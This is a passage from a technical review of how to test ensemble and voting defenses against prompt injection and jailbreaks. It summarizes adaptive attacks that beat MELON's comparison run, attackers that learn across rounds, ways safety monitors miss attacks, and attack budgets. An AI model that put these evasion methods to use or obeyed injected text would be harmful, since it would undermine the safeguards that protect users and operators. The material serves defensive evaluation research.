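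The results depend on the model as well as the defense. On GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. They write that prompting defenses add no robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the Spotlighting result. They also expect running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

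None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested takes a vote, smooths the prompt with random edits, or has a judge choose among several responses. They also left out "plan-then-execute" defenses, in which an agent decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted data. Most of their attacks would certainly fail against these, because text that arrives later can't change the plan. Such defenses suit only some tasks, since many plans depend on what the agent reads. The study shows that a near-zero ASR means little when nobody has adapted the attack to the defense, but it doesn't show that voting fails.

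### MELON and the second run

MELON is the closest of the 12 to a multi-sample defense. It runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tools' outputs. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first, MELON attributes those calls to instructions in the tools' outputs rather than to the user. Feature squeezing similarly compares versions of an image, but it looks for disagreement rather than agreement.

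Without information about MELON, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker LLM a full description of the defense, the rate rose to 95%. The attacker quickly found text that took effect in the normal run but not in the second one, so comparing the two runs did not detect the attack.

This trick exploits the difference between the two requests. It wouldn't transfer directly to SmoothLLM or SecInfer, where every sample processes the same request and the attack usually has to succeed in several samples. But any defense that treats one run as a check on another could have a similar weakness, because an attacker may be able to make the runs behave differently.

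MELON's second run didn't add many queries to successful attacks either. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 20 queries with MELON and 13 without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians were 110 and 58.

### Attackers who learn from each round

An attack can also look weak because the test stops too early. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios, such as an agent that must not reveal a password or one that decides whether to accept a research paper. An attacker LLM gets up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender responded to its earlier attempts, while the defender starts afresh each round.

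Three models played both roles in every combination, five times per scenario, which makes 945 contests:

| Defender | ASR in the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so even these figures are too low for an attacker who runs more rounds.

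Learning from earlier attempts mattered more than the number of attempts. In three scenarios, attackers with 15 tries won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not.

In another test, giving the defender a memory also cut the attack success rate, from 57% to 31%. An attack tailored to this defender succeeded only 15% of the time, which suggests that the tailoring was poor and that a better attacker could succeed more often. A real attacker could also open a new session, so the defender would have to keep its memory across all of an account's sessions.

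The averages hide large differences between models. In a larger test with 60 contests per model, the attacker got the password from Opus 38 times and from Gemini 12 times. A forged reviewer score worked on Gemini 47 times but never on Opus. These differences are encouraging for a vote among different models. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the other models, only 12% worked, compared with 67% on the original target. But they didn't search for attacks that work on several models at once, and that search defeated diverse ensembles in vision.

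### Why text is harder to test than images

No automated attack on text is as strong as PGD is on images, and an automated search can miss many attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues had both a search and human participants attack the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every one. The comparison somewhat favors the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

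Scoring is harder too. Rando and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2026 under the new title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that a defense can get a near-perfect score by filtering outputs with a model similar to the judge that scores the test. The filter blocks what the judge would flag, and the test doesn't count the attacks that both miss. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update closed models without notice, so a later team may be testing a different system under the same name.

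Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. That is becoming less true now that an attacker LLM can read a paper about a defense and plan an attack on it, as happened with MELON.

### An ordered test

The failures of image defenses suggest testing a multi-sample defense in the following order. The early steps take little effort and often show that the later results would be meaningless.

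1. Measure each member alone, with at least two kinds of attack. Of the 64 attempts that got past the guard model of Alotaibi and Ahmed, only three succeeded with both the genetic search and the rewriting attack. If every member usually fails alone but the combination almost never does, the attack has probably failed to deal with the combination.

2. Attack the undefended model with the same requests and budget, and do it more than once, since repeated runs show how much of the agreement between safeguards comes from the requests themselves. A low ASR without the defense means the test can't say much about the defense. For example, AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini with MELON, but it never worked on GPT-5 Mini without MELON either.

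3. Replace the combining rule with a simpler one, search against that version, and try the results on the real defense. For a vote of ten, the attacker can use the share of responses that comply, which gives a search more to follow than the verdict does. For a judge, the attacker can first see what happens when the system returns a random candidate. If prompts built against the simpler version beat the real defense more often than prompts built directly against it, the rule was hiding a weakness from the direct attack.

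4. Average over the randomness. The attacker should score each candidate on several fresh draws of the defense's random choices, then test the winners on new draws. A success rate that climbs as the number of draws goes up is a sign that the original attack was following noise.

5. Raise the budget until the results level off. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, show how misleading a small budget can be. They used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and tried to make a model call an irrelevant tool in 100 scenarios. With 150 queries and an older Gemini model as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100. With Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, it resisted in 87, and when the budget rose to 320 queries, in 66. A curve that is still rising when the test stops gives only a lower limit on the ASR.

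The attacker should also be able to learn from earlier test cases. When attackers started with an empty list of strategies and added each successful one, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty.

An adaptive attack should also be compared with the same number of independent tries. In an early experiment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), ten adaptive rounds did worse than repeating the first round ten times would have. The adaptation in such an attack isn't helping, so surviving it is weak evidence that a defense can withstand adaptive attacks.

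6. Allow repeated tries, and report the measured success after one, ten and 50 submissions. The formula for independent tries isn't a good substitute, because some requests hardly ever succeed. The rate per submission can look tiny even for a broken defense. In the human competition, only 0.4% of submissions beat MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. A low rate for one try and a high one for 50 means the defense mostly delays the attacker.

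7. Verify the attacks with separate code. The error that exaggerated the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows why attackers need this, but a scoring mistake can also favor the defense. The checker should therefore get some responses that are known successes, much like the unit test for image attacks, and if it misses them, the reported ASR is too low. People should read a sample as well. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its score against one defense just by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense, so they checked all their attacks by hand.

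8. Report refusals of harmless requests and success on ordinary tasks, with and without an attack. PIGuard had the lowest ASR in the table above, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it. If the ASR and the task success fall together, the defense may simply be making the model less useful. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) recommends scoring both in one threat model, so that developers can't improve one number by ignoring the other.

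At any step, an adaptive attack with a lower ASR than the static one is a sign of a weak search. Some tests of Semantic Smoothing had this result.

### Votes, guards and reasoning at equal compute

A defense that runs a model ten times should be compared with other ways of spending the same computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation for the arithmetic in a model run:

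operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters handles a request and response of 1,000 tokens in total. One run takes about 16 trillion operations. A vote of ten adds nine runs, or 144 trillion operations, and the defender could spend those in other ways:

| Option | Extra operations |
|---|---|
| Nine more runs of the 8-billion-parameter model | 144 trillion |
| One guard with 72 billion parameters that reads the 1,000 tokens | 144 trillion |
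| 9,000 more tokens of reasoning in the original run | 144 trillion |

The nine runs and the longer reasoning can take different amounts of time even when they use the same amount of computation, because the runs can happen in parallel, whereas a model has to write its reasoning one token after another. The table also leaves out the computation needed to judge each response for the vote.

No study seems to have compared all three options at equal compute against an adaptive attacker, but there is evidence on each.

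Longer reasoning helps most when the rule is clear. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models. In one test, a web page contained injected instructions to output a particular word, and with enough reasoning the ASR fell to zero in most settings. In another, 40 people tried to get prohibited content from one of the models. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level of reasoning to 22.6 at the highest, but hardly changed across the three levels in between.

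More reasoning made little difference against an attacker LLM that could reword harmful requests. The attacker removed the obvious bad intent and asked for the same information in a form that the model's rules arguably allowed, and more reasoning doesn't resolve ambiguity in the rules.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in open models. When the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, but Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at any reasoning length. The attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the model, and the paper left voting and other parallel methods for later work. Longer reasoning can also expose more secrets or harmful details if users can read it.

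For jailbreaks, reasoning may only shift the balance between two kinds of error. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with and without reasoning. The usual outcome stayed the same on 70% to 97% of the prompts. Where it changed, each model either refused more harmful requests or wrongly refused fewer harmless ones, but never both. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome, so voting over several continuations of one line of reasoning would add very little.

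Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report somewhat more positive results in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. Most of the nine reasoning models they tested held up better under repeated pressure from a user than ordinary models did, but all nine still had weaknesses.

The evidence that one large guard works better than several small ones is weak. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard with 9 billion parameters had an average detection score of 38.8%, an ensemble of such guards had 37.1%, and a single guard with 27 billion parameters had 40.4%. An ensemble of three would take about as much computation as the large guard. But on jailbreaks alone, the ensemble beat the single small guard by two points. None of the attacks targeted the guards. Letting a guard reason longer doesn't necessarily help.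 In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Qwen3.6 27B used many more tokens when it reasoned step by step, but its detection score didn't rise on any of four types of prompt.

Of the three methods, plain voting has the least support as a defense against prompt injection. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it usually did worse than a single response with reasoning, which takes a fraction of the computation. SecInfer did far better than either, so extra samples can be worth the computation if the selector is good. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that extra samples also helped with harmless changes in wording when there was a suitable way to choose among them.

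A defender should also test ordinary code, the option that takes the least compute. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets through nine defense setups. All the setups that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this when the developer can specify exactly which secret to block, but it can't recognize harmful advice in general.

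### How much computation should an attacker get?

Ehghaghi and colleagues object to judging defenses by what an attacker with an unlimited budget could do, because real attackers have limited money and choose attacks that are worth the cost. Other areas of computer security measure a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and a defense that makes attacks expensive enough can deter attackers without being perfect. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose plotting the attack success rate against the computation spent, because the success rate within ten queries is the same whether attacks succeed on the first query or the tenth.

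The proposal is good, but the measured attacks required too little compute to reassure defenders much. Against Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed an average of about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, PAIR needed 39 trillion, and ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. A data-center GPU can do even the largest of these in a few seconds. Increasing the compute that GCG needs doesn't help much if templates still work. Attacking the 7-billion-parameter model took 20 times as much compute as attacking the half-billion-parameter version with GCG, but less than three times as much with templates.

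Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation, but they distinguish these from a defense that someone could break with a day on a GPU cluster. In their own attacks, the median successful search took only between 13 and 110 queries. Carlini and colleagues give a reason for using strong attacks that doesn't depend on real attackers. They argue that the gap between people and machines under deliberate attack is a measure of progress in machine learning, and that a weak attack gives a poor measurement of that gap.

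*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of tools for testing LLMs, counts the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample responses to it. This is useful because an attacker can often search for a prompt privately on an open model and reuse it, while repeated sampling happens on the defender's system, where the operator can notice and block it.

A query budget that looks realistic today may not stay that way as attacker models improve. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted at least 73% of the time against each of three weaker Gemini attackers with 150 queries. Against Gemini 4 Argon with the same number of queries, it resisted only 34% of the time. Developers who rely on attacks being expensive would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger attacker model comes out.
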